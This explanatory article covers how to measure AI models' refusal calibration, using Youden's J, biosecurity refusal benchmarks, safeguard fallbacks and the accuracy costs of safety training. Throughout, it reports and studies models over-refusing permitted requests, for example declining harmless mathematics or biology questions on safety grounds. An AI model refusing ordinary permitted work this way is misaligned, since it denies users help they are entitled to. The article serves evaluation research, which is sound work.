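Youden's J is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. It is 1 for a model that refuses every forbidden request and no permitted ones. It is 0 for any model that refuses both kinds equally often, and negative for one that refuses permitted requests more often. Here are four invented models, each tested on 100 forbidden and 100 permitted requests.

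| Model | Forbidden requests refused | Permitted requests refused | Overall refusal rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100 | 100 | 100% | 0 |
| Strict | 95 | 60 | 77.5% | 0.35 |
| Selective | 80 | 5 | 42.5% | 0.75 |
| Refuses nothing | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The strict model refuses nearly twice as often as the selective one but is much worse at telling the two kinds of request apart.

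J depends heavily on which harmless requests are in the test. In the 1,000-question example, the later model refused 40 of the 50 forbidden questions, a hit rate of 80%. It also refused 100 of the 950 permitted questions, a false-alarm rate of 10.5%, so J is about 0.69. But all 100 of those refusals were in chemistry and biology, which had only 200 permitted questions. Within those subjects, the false-alarm rate is 50% and J is 0.30. The history and literature questions raised J because the model was unlikely to refuse them.

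J can also change when only strictness changes. Suppose a filter gives every request a danger score and blocks those above a threshold. The scores of harmless and harmful requests each follow a bell curve, with the centres two standard deviations apart. A threshold halfway between the centres gives a hit rate of 84%, a false-alarm rate of 16% and a J of 0.68. Lowering the threshold by one standard deviation raises the hit rate to 98% and the false-alarm rate to 50%, so J falls to 0.48. The AUROC (here, the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one) stays at 0.92, because moving the threshold doesn't change how the filter ranks requests. Evaluators who have the scores should therefore report AUROC as well as J.

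J also gives the two rates equal weight, which may not suit a public product. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, then out of every million requests, the selective model in the table would refuse 800 harmful ones and 49,950 harmless ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm comes from refusing a harmless request and from answering a harmful one.

### RefusalBench

Weidener and colleagues applied this analysis to 19 models in May 2026. They wrote 47 sets of three prompts, with each set describing the same kind of protein-design task for three different targets. In one set, the task is to design a protein that binds tightly to a human receptor, a tuberculosis protein or a toxin from *Staphylococcus* bacteria. They classified each target as benign, borderline or dual-use (useful for both legitimate research and harm) using fixed rules based on public databases. Because the task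 stays the same, a difference in refusals within a set should come mostly from the target.

They also wrote 15 prompts that any well-behaved model should refuse, each with an explicitly harmful aim and no defensive or medical purpose. The table gives results for six of the models. J compares the dual-use and benign prompts.

| Model | All 141 prompts refused | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | J | Clearly harmful refused |
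|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 | 96% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.01 | 1.3% |

Grok 4.20 had the highest J of the 19 models but ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate. Kimi K2.6 ranked first by refusal rate but barely discriminated. Anyone using overall refusal rate to measure safety would therefore have ranked these two models in the wrong order.

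Grok 4.20's first place is less certain. It led the runner-up, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had a J of 0.68, by 0.11. If a model's five attempts at a prompt usually agree, each rate is based on about 47 independent results, and that lead has a margin of error of roughly 0.18. The gap between Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 is far too large to be due to chance.

A high J is good only if the model should refuse the dual-use prompts. Someone who wants a protein that binds to a toxin may be trying to make an antidote, and Weidener and colleagues deliberately kept a legitimate research context in these prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 17% of the dual-use prompts but 96% of the clearly harmful ones. Calculating the hit rate from the clearly harmful prompts instead raises its J from 0.13 to 0.92. Under a policy that lets researchers work on dangerous targets for defensive purposes, 0.92 is the fairer figure.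 Weidener and colleagues prefer to use the dual-use prompts because they are a harder test, but recommend that evaluators say which set they used.

J excludes the borderline tier, where Opus 4.6 refused 91.5% of prompts and Grok 4.20 refused 54.0%. Weidener and colleagues say that independent experts would have to judge each case to determine which model was right.

Their comparison of three successive Claude Opus models comes closer to a before-and-after test. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically. Opus 4.7 refused 23 more prompts, 21 of them benign, and continued to refuse every prompt that had been refused before. J fell from 0.67 to 0.23. The researchers call this a regression in calibration. The change resembles the effect of lowering the threshold on an unchanged classifier, so it doesn't establish that Opus 4.7 became worse at recognising danger.

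Training may not have caused the refusals. Nearly all of those from the Claude models cited a safety policy, which suggested to the team that the responses came from a small set of standard refusals. The team attributes the results to everything between the user and the model, including any filters, rather than to the weights.

A refusal rate also depends on what counts as a refusal. GPT-5.4 Mini directly declined 27.2% of the dual-use prompts and deflected another 14.9%, for example by answering a narrower question. RefusalBench counts both as refusals in its results, although its methods section excludes deflections from the headline measure. Nine of the 18 leading models also gave partial help with at least a tenth of the dual-use prompts while refusing fewer than half. A partially helpful reply could be a full procedure with a warning attached or a harmless summary, and a refusal rate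 doesn't distinguish between them.

### Hazards hidden in routine-looking work

RefusalBench states the target openly in each prompt. *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tests the harder skill of recognizing a concealed hazard. Its benchmark has 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 hazardous tasks that look like ordinary research. According to LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, 16 combinations of model and agent software refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly all of them refused a larger share of the routine tasks than of the hazardous ones, so their J is negative.

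The likely reason is wording. The routine tasks were full of terms such as "pathogen", while the writers of the hazardous tasks had avoided obvious warning words. LatchBio also cites a correlation of 0.91 between the two refusal rates as evidence that surface text triggers both, but the rates would also correlate if some models were simply stricter than others. Better evidence comes from GPT-5.5, where a filter in the provider's interface refused 40% of routine tasks before the model could reason about them, and only 4% were refused afterwards.

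### BioTIER and the edge of the policy

BioTIER covers a wider range of biology, and its policy takes the user into account. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts, which fall into three tiers.

| Tier | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance | 249 | No ordinary user |
| Biomedical dual-use research | 149 | Verified researchers only |
| Related biology | 144 | Everyone |

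For a member of the public, a model should refuse catastrophe-avoidance and dual-use prompts, the first two tiers, and answer the third. For a verified researcher, it should answer the dual-use prompts too. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that a model called Beam refused 62.9% of the catastrophe-avoidance prompts and 67.3% of the dual-use ones. For the public, both figures measure correct refusals. If Beam behaved the same way with verified researchers, the 67.3% would measure incorrect refusals, and Beam would be refusing permitted requests slightly more often than forbidden ones.

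Marshall and colleagues ran each prompt ten times on 52 models. The models refused between 5.6% (DeepSeek-V3.1) and 96.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the high-risk prompts. Most models answered more than 98% of the related-biology prompts, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% and Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%.

Opus 4.7's J on BioTIER is 0.955 − 0.213, or 0.74, compared with 0.23 on RefusalBench. Grok 4.20 was well ahead of Opus 4.6 on RefusalBench, but on BioTIER its J is at most 0.78, while Opus 4.6's is at least 0.80. The harmless prompts in RefusalBench are all protein-design tasks, while those in BioTIER are generally shorter and more conceptual. J from either test therefore isn't a general measure of how well a model recognises dangerous biology.

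Marshall and colleagues found that the harmless prompts Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 wrongly refused clustered in ten of the 24 themes in the related-biology tier. These ten themes lie close to the boundary, such as high-level questions about virology, biosafety or bioweapons. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* interprets the refusals as errors of judgment at the edge of risk rather than blanket refusals of biology. Some may also reflect a difference in policy, since a refusal that SecureBio counts as an over-refusal could be warranted under Anthropic's policy if Anthropic draws the line more strictly.

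Because of this clustering, a test with only easy harmless questions will miss most over-refusals. Reviewers also disagree most about questions near the boundary. In the 1,000-question example, suppose 22 of the 28 disputed questions are among the 140 that the later model refused.

Averages can also hide themes where models answer high-risk prompts they should refuse. One theme, which Marshall and colleagues keep anonymous for safety, accounted for 42% to 45% of the high-risk prompts that the four strictest models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in that theme.

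### A score that moved in a week

Refusal scores can change even when the developer hasn't announced a new model. Marshall and colleagues retested four models in July 2026 and found that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 73.5% of high-risk prompts, up from 45.5%, while its refusal rate on harmless prompts hardly changed. In the earlier test, the refusals came from the model. In the retest, almost all came from blocks in the interface, so Google had probably added or tightened a filter.

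SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports a change in the other direction. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless prompts on October 29, 2026, and 56.7% on November 5, a difference of about 28 of the 144 prompts. It refused about 99% of the high-risk prompts both times. J therefore rose from about 0.36 to 0.56, entirely because the model refused fewer harmless prompts.

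SecureBio traced the change to fewer blocks in the interface. This fits Anthropic's November statement that it had continued to reduce false positives from its safety classifiers. Someone who tested Opus 5.5 in October and its successor in November could have attributed an improvement to the successor's training when it came from an adjusted filter. Rerunning the older model on the same day as the newer one would guard against this mistake.

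### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis launched a broader index in December 2026. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes five tests that include harmful and harmless requests about the same types of harm. Four are adapted from public tests, including OR-Bench and FORTRESS. The fifth checks whether common techniques can get around refusals.

The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns. It leaves out subjects such as bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgment, and data privacy, where it depends on context. These exclusions make the labels easier to defend, but they also mean the index doesn't measure how a model handles disputed requests.

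Its score averages the refusal rate on harmful requests and the answer rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. If the score is an ordinary weighted average, the choice of weight changes how the four invented models above rank. With a weight of 70% on refusals, the selective model scores 84.5 and the strict one 78.5. The strict model moves ahead once the weight passes about 79%. At 90%, a model that refuses everything scores 90, higher than either. With equal weights, the average ranks models in the same order as J.

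Scale Labs' *FORTRESS* shows that a model's risk and over-refusal scores can be far apart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, scored 14.09 out of 100 for risk and 21.8 for over-refusal. DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.05 for risk and 0.06 for over-refusal.

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own interfaces and runs open-weight models without safety classifiers. This is realistic, because someone with the weights can leave the classifiers out. But a gap between a closed model and an open one could come from the closed model's classifiers, so it isn't evidence about the models' safety training.

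### When "I don't know" is the right response

When a model abstains from an answerable question because of uncertainty, it is right to do so if it would probably have got the answer wrong. A content policy doesn't settle this. In the 1,000-question example, the earlier model answered 50 of the 60 questions on which the later model abstained because of uncertainty, getting 15 right and 35 wrong. Withholding those answers lowers accuracy by 1.5 points but raises the score for correct minus incorrect answers by 2.0. By that standard the later model was right to abstain on those 50 questions, provided its own answers would have been about as unreliable.

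AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues published in 2025, brings together 20 datasets that include unanswerable questions. Some ask about things nobody knows, and others leave out necessary details or rest on a false premise. For example, a problem might ask how many apples are left without saying how many there were at the start. The researchers tested 20 models and found that larger ones were little better at abstaining. Further training for reasoning made abstention 24% worse on average, even in mathematics and science.

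A test like this also needs answerable questions, since a model that always says "I don't know" would score perfectly on the unanswerable ones. The evaluator can then use J again, counting abstentions on unanswerable questions as hits and abstentions on answerable ones as false alarms. The evaluator should keep these results separate from the refusal scores, because a model might recognise missing information well and still refuse harmless chemistry questions.

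The wording of the option to abstain may also matter. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised two multiple-choice tests that let a model decline to answer, and now varies the wording of that option among ten phrases. This makes it harder for a model to score well by learning when to pick one particular phrase.

### The full ledger for the 1,000-question example

With the policy labels and the reasons for abstaining, the evaluator can now assign every part of the 12.8-point drop.

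| Group of questions | Questions | Correct before | Correct after | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models answered | 790 | 664 | 648 | −1.6 points |
| Only the later model answered | 10 | 0 | 8 | +0.8 points |
| Warranted refusals | 40 | 25 | 0 | −2.5 points |
| Over-refusals | 100 | 80 | 0 | −8.0 points |
| New uncertainty abstentions | 50 | 15 | 0 | −1.5 points |
| Neither model answered | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
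| Total | 1,000 | 784 | 656 | −12.8 points |

Over-refusals account for more than three-fifths of the drop, so the developer should look first at where training set the refusal boundary. The 2.5 points lost to warranted refusals result from the policy itself.

The split between over-refusals and warranted refusals depends on how the 22 disputed questions that the later model refused are classified. The third reviewer judged 11 of them forbidden and 11 permitted. Suppose the earlier model answered seven of the forbidden questions and nine of the permitted ones correctly. If the policy forbade all 22, over-refusals would account for 7.1 points of the drop and warranted refusals for 3.4. If it permitted all 22, over-refusals would account for 8.7 points and warranted refusals for 1.8. Over-refusal is the largest part of the drop in both cases.

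The ledger doesn't show when a model answers a question it should have refused. The later model answered ten questions that the policy forbids, and the seven it got right raised its score. The evaluator should therefore report the 80% hit rate beside the ledger. Otherwise, a model that ignored the policy would look better than one that followed it.

The three rows for newly unanswered questions count the earlier model's correct answers, so they hide part of the 2.2-point capability loss found with forced answers.

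## Published cases taken apart

Published results rarely include a label for every response, so we can't fully separate capability loss from added refusals. Some results still allow a partial separation, either because the developer tested the same weights twice or because the numbers make one of the causes unlikely.

### Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 have the same weights, so training can't explain a difference between their scores. Anthropic's summary of results covers both models on four tests and also covers the fallback, Opus 4.8.

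| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Gap | Opus 4.8 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 95.5% | 95.0% | 0.5 points | 88.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder repairs) | 80.3% | 80.0% | 0.3 points | 69.2% |
| OSWorld-Verified (computer use) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 0 | 83.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (coding) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 3.7 points | 82.7% |

The gaps look like the cost of the safeguards, but a capable fallback hides most of that cost. If the safeguards don't affect the attempts they leave alone, then:

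gap = share of attempts diverted × (Mythos 5's success rate on them − success rate with the fallback)

On OSWorld-Verified, Opus 4.8 scores only 1.6 points below Mythos 5. Even if the safeguards had diverted half of the attempts to Opus 4.8, we would expect Fable 5's score to fall by less than a point. Equal scores for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 therefore don't show that the safeguards never triggered.

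For Terminal-Bench, Anthropic also reported that 93 of 445 attempts (20.9%) were diverted to the fallback. Dividing the 3.7-point gap by 0.209 gives 17.7, so the success rate on diverted attempts was about 17.7 points lower than Mythos 5's would have been on the same tasks. If those tasks were of average difficulty for Mythos 5, it would have solved 88% of them, and the fallback solved about 70%. Without the fallback, Fable 5 would have scored 69.6%, so blocking lowered the score by an estimated 18.4 points and the fallback recovered 14.7 of them.

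Without the assumption about difficulty, Fable 5's unaided score could be anywhere from 63.4% to 79.1%. The lower figure applies if every diverted attempt succeeded, and the upper one if Fable 5 solved everything it handled alone.

A 70% success rate is low for Opus 4.8, which scored 82.7% on the whole test. The diverted tasks may have been harder, or Opus 4.8 may have struggled with work that another model had half finished. The 3.7-point gap could also be chance, since its margin of error would be about 4.5 points if the attempts were independent. Anthropic and Harbor, which maintains the test's leaderboard, ran GPT-5.5 in the same agent software at the same effort setting and got 83% and 81%. Comparing Mythos 5 and Fable 5 task by task would give a more precise estimate.

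Identical weights can still produce different behaviour, even though they rule out damage from training. The hidden limits that Anthropic withdrew in June modified the model's capabilities while it ran, and early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures. Those limits covered only frontier AI development, so they probably didn't affect these four tests.

The choice of tests matters more. All four involve coding or computer use, and the summary doesn't give scores for both models on any test of biology, where the safeguards are meant to intervene. It gives a score on the biology test BioMysteryBench for Mythos 5 but not for Fable 5.

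A broad average can also make a performance drop look small. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 use its fallback for roughly 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index. If the fallback scored 10 points lower on those tasks, the index would fall by only 0.8 points.

### The 5.1 and 5.2 pairs

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also share their weights. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, though they still block some harmless uses. If Fable 5.1 scores higher than Fable 5, the cause could be better weights or a looser filter. Comparing Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 avoids most of this problem.

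In Anthropic's tests on factual questions without web access, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. Artificial Analysis found the same pattern between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Because the pattern also appears in the Mythos models, the increase in guessing probably comes from the weights rather than the filter.

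Outsiders have had to work without this comparison. Vals AI's Fable 5.1 results, for example, include the number of diverted tasks but no run of the unfiltered model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes another pair of versions that share one underlying model, and says organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. An approved organisation could run both versions on its own questions.

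### The "Safety Tax" experiment

When developers change the weights, capability loss is again a possible explanation. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Its main model, s1.1-32B, was an ordinary chat model that other researchers had trained to reason.

The team trained it to refuse harmful requests in five passes over 1,000 examples. They tried two kinds of example. DirectRefusal, which they built, follows each harmful question with the same one-line thought, "I should not answer this question!", and then a refusal. SafeChain, from an earlier project, has long and varied reasoning before the reply.

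| | Before learning to reason | Reasoning model | After SafeChain | After DirectRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 (competition mathematics) | 16.67% | 40.00% | 30.00% | 13.33% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 40.40% | 58.59% | 51.52% | 35.35% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 65.20% | 91.60% | 87.40% | 48.80% |
| Average of the three | 40.76% | 63.40% | 56.31% | 32.49% |
| Harmful answers | 16.70% | 60.40% | 30.80% | 0.80% |

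Average accuracy fell by 7.09 points with SafeChain and by 30.91 with DirectRefusal. After DirectRefusal, the model scored lower on all three tests than it had before its reasoning training.

The SafeChain loss is less certain than it looks. AIME24 has only 30 problems but counts for a third of the average, so three extra failures there account for nearly half of the 7.09 points. Across all 728 questions in the three tests, the model got 38 fewer right with SafeChain, a drop of 5.2 points with a margin of error of about 4.3. With DirectRefusal it got 268 fewer right, far too many to be chance.

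Huang and colleagues didn't train a control on harmless data, so some of either drop could be ordinary forgetting. Results from another of their models, LIMO32B, make this a serious possibility. SafeChain training lowered that model's GPQA score by about 8 points, while its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. If that loss in GPQA score is real, greater safety can't explain it.

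A third model, DeepSeek32B, lost only about one point on GPQA after SafeChain training. SafeChain's examples came from a related DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues suggest that training on text similar to a model's own output does less damage. This might also help explain why the SafeChain paper reported gains on some reasoning tests where Huang and colleagues found losses.

Huang and colleagues counted correct final answers but didn't report how many questions each model refused, so the 268 correct answers lost after DirectRefusal could have become mistakes, refusals or a mixture. Later work has mostly treated them as a loss of reasoning ability. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), for example, says that DirectRefusal can impose "a substantial reasoning cost".

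With the saved responses, an evaluator could largely separate added refusals from capability loss. DirectRefusal teaches one exact refusal sentence, so searching the model's reasoning for it should catch most of the refusals. The evaluator could then compare accuracy on the matched questions.

Two further runs would help. In one, the evaluator would write the first few words of a normal solution and let the model continue. If accuracy recovered, the model still had the ability. In the other, the evaluator would train a control model on harmless questions with correct answers and equally short reasoning. If its scores fell as far, the short reasoning would be the likely cause.

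### Shortened reasoning

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEPATH*, repeated both kinds of training on two smaller models, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B. After DirectRefusal, the 7B model's score fell by 20 points on AIME24 and by about 16 on GPQA. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed, from 52.5% to 52.7%. Widespread forgetting of facts should have lowered that score too, so it is a less likely explanation for the drops.

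The DirectRefusal models also spent much less time on the reasoning tests. Jeung and colleagues infer that training on instant refusals teaches a model to reason less. That is plausible, but the models would also have finished sooner if they had refused some of the questions, because refusals are short.

The tests on models without the safety training are more informative. They use two methods that shorten a model's reasoning without changing its weights. ZeroThink closes the reasoning section before the model writes anything. LessThink fills it with a sentence saying the model can answer without thinking much.

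| | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model, unchanged | 47% | 55% | 95% |
| 7B, DirectRefusal training | 27% | 39% | 85% |
| 7B, ZeroThink | 23% | 37% | 81% |
| 7B, LessThink | 10% | 40% | 72% |
| 8B model, unchanged | 53% | 44% | 90% |
| 8B, DirectRefusal training | 37% | 41% | 87% |
| 8B, ZeroThink | 40% | 45% | 86% |
| 8B, LessThink | 10% | 33% | 66% |

For both models, ZeroThink produced scores close to those after DirectRefusal training. Forgetting can't explain ZeroThink's scores, because the weights stayed the same. Refusals might be part of the cause, since *STAR-S* (2026) found that ZeroThink raised a 14B model's refusals on XSTest's harmless prompts from 10.4% to 30.8%. LessThink lowered both models' scores on all three tests. That drop is harder to explain by refusals, because LessThink's sentence commits the model to answering.

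This is good evidence that shortened reasoning can cause large losses on questions a model does answer. It doesn't prove that DirectRefusal works this way, because two methods can produce the same total by failing on different questions.

SafeChain's loss in Huang and colleagues' experiment is more likely to consist of wrong answers than refusals, perhaps because of forgetting. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found that SafeChain training reduced refusals in a sample of 500 harmless requests. Shorter reasoning is also an unlikely cause, because Jeung and colleagues found that SafeChain models took about as long as the originals, which suggests their reasoning wasn't much shorter.

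### Changing the opening sentence

Jeung and colleagues proposed SafePath, a method that avoids most of the loss. They train the model to begin its reasoning about a harmful request with the words "Let's think about safety first" and leave the rest of its reasoning untrained.

SafePath lowered the 7B model's average accuracy on AIME24, GPQA and MATH500 by 1.3 points, while DirectRefusal lowered it by 15.2. On the 8B model, the average fell by 2.0 points with SafePath and 7.8 with DirectRefusal. However, SafePath lowered the 8B model's MATH500 score by 6.4 points, more than either of the other methods did.

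The amount of training could explain some of the difference. On the 7B model, training took about 4 minutes with SafePath and 8.5 hours with DirectRefusal. Jeung and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, training the 8B model with the same settings but a different opening sentence.

| Opening sentence | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 53.3% | 44.4% | 90.4% |
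| "Let's think about safety first" | 50.0% | 48.0% | 84.0% |
| "I can't answer this question for safety reasons" | 36.7% | 42.9% | 75.8% |
| "I think it's a harmful request" | 30.0% | 41.4% | 47.6% |

Changing only the wording of the training sentence shifted the MATH500 score by as much as 36 points. The published examples suggest that the difference came from refusals. On a harmless currency problem, the SafePath model worked out the answer, while the models trained on the other two sentences refused. One of them said it had to avoid giving financial advice.

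At least some of the 43-point drop in mathematics came from over-refusal rather than lost ability. Jeung and colleagues don't say how much, because they didn't count the refusals. DirectRefusal trains the model to produce a very similar sentence, so Huang and colleagues' model may also have refused harmless mathematics.

Training or instructing a model to be cautious doesn't always make it refuse questions on capability tests. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested defences for diffusion language models, which generate text by gradually filling in blanks. Two of the defences raised refusals on XSTest by 8 and 16 points, yet the models refused fewer than 1% of questions on average across three tests of science, mathematics and coding. Evaluators therefore have to count refusals on the mathematics test itself rather than infer them from XSTest.

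### SafePath and STAR-1 on harmless requests

SafePath preserved most of the 7B model's reasoning accuracy, but it also made the model refuse many more harmless prompts, which the mathematics tests didn't measure. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested versions of the same model on XSTest's harmless prompts. The original refused 1.6%, the SafePath version 41.2% and a version trained on the STAR-1 dataset 36.4%. If they used all 250 harmless prompts, those rates correspond to 4, 103 and 91 refusals.

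All of these refusals are over-refusals by the test's labels, and the increases are far too large to be due to chance. But XSTest doesn't measure whether answers are correct, so it can't show whether the models' remaining answers got worse.

*STAR-1* describes a set of about 1,000 examples in which a model reasons through a written safety policy before it responds. The paper reports only a small loss of reasoning ability. Both methods, then, seem to reduce mainly the model's willingness to answer, as with OLMo-32B, whose refusals rose while its accuracy held steady.

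The size of STAR-1's effect is in doubt. In *STAR-S*, a 14B model from the same family refused 10.4% of XSTest prompts before STAR-1 training and 14.4% after. That four-point rise could be chance. Before training, the 14B model also refused more than six times as often as Fu and colleagues' 7B model, so the teams may have detected refusals differently or used different settings, though model size could matter too. Scoring both sets of responses with the same judge would help explain the disagreement.

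One example suggests that individual words can trigger these refusals. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a harmless request containing the word "weed". A STAR-1 model refused it, but a model trained to judge the user's intent answered it.

Developers can reduce over-refusal by changing the responses in safety training examples. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained two versions of Llama-3.1-8B on the same number of safety examples. One version's examples had responses that only stated a refusal, and the other's had responses that only explained why the request was harmful. With 1,024 examples, the model trained on bare refusals complied with 24% of XSTest's safe prompts, while the one trained on explanations complied with 71%. Protection was almost as strong with explanations, as that model complied with 3% of AdvBench's harmful requests,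 compared with 1% for the model trained on bare refusals.

### Lower accuracy with few refusals

The clearest sign of capability loss would be a model that refuses almost nothing and still gets more questions wrong. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* comes close to finding one. The paper trained Gemma-2-9B in several ways, including on plain examples of good responses and on the same examples with added reasoning about whether each request was safe.

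| Gemma-2-9B | XSTest prompts refused | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain examples | 36.0% | 53–55% |
| Examples with safety reasoning | 0.8% | 40–44% |

The accuracy figures are ranges because the team measured them while shifting the models' internal states towards or away from refusal. The model trained with safety reasoning refused almost nothing on XSTest but scored about 12 points lower on MMLU than the model trained on plain examples. If refusals explained the difference, the model trained with safety reasoning should have scored higher.

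The results for Llama-3.1-8B were similar. The version trained with safety reasoning refused fewer XSTest prompts than the version trained on plain examples (42.8% vs. 59.6%), but it also scored lower on MMLU (31.5% vs. 35.5%).

This evidence has several weaknesses. The team used only 200 MMLU questions, so the 12-point difference has a margin of error of about 10 points. They didn't count refusals on MMLU, and they compared training methods with each other rather than with the model before training. They also didn't establish why the scores differed. The extra reasoning might have displaced the model's knowledge, or it might have led to long replies that ran out of space before the answer, in which case the difference would be an artefact.

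### The cases by cause

| Case | Change | Most likely cause | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 compared with Mythos 5 on Terminal-Bench | −3.7 points | Filter blocks, with most of the cost hidden by the fallback | Strong that training isn't the cause; weak on the exact cost |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | −30.9 points on average | Shortened reasoning, over-refusal or both | Strong that the score fell; the split is unknown |
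| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | −7.1 points on average | Wrong answers, perhaps from forgetting | Weak, with no harmless control |
| 7B model with LessThink | −24.5 points on average | Shortened reasoning | Strong, but involves no safety training |
| 8B model taught to open with "I think it's a harmful request" | −42.8 points on MATH500 | Over-refusal, at least in part | Moderate, with matched settings but no count of refusals |
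| 7B model after SafePath | +39.6 points in XSTest refusals | Over-refusal | Strong for this model |
| R1-Distill models after STAR-1 | +34.8 points (7B) and +4.0 points (14B) in XSTest refusals | Over-refusal | Strong for the 7B model; weak for the 14B |
| Gemma-2-9B with safety reasoning, compared with plain examples | About −12 points on MMLU | Worse answers | Weak to moderate, with 200 questions and no score from before training |
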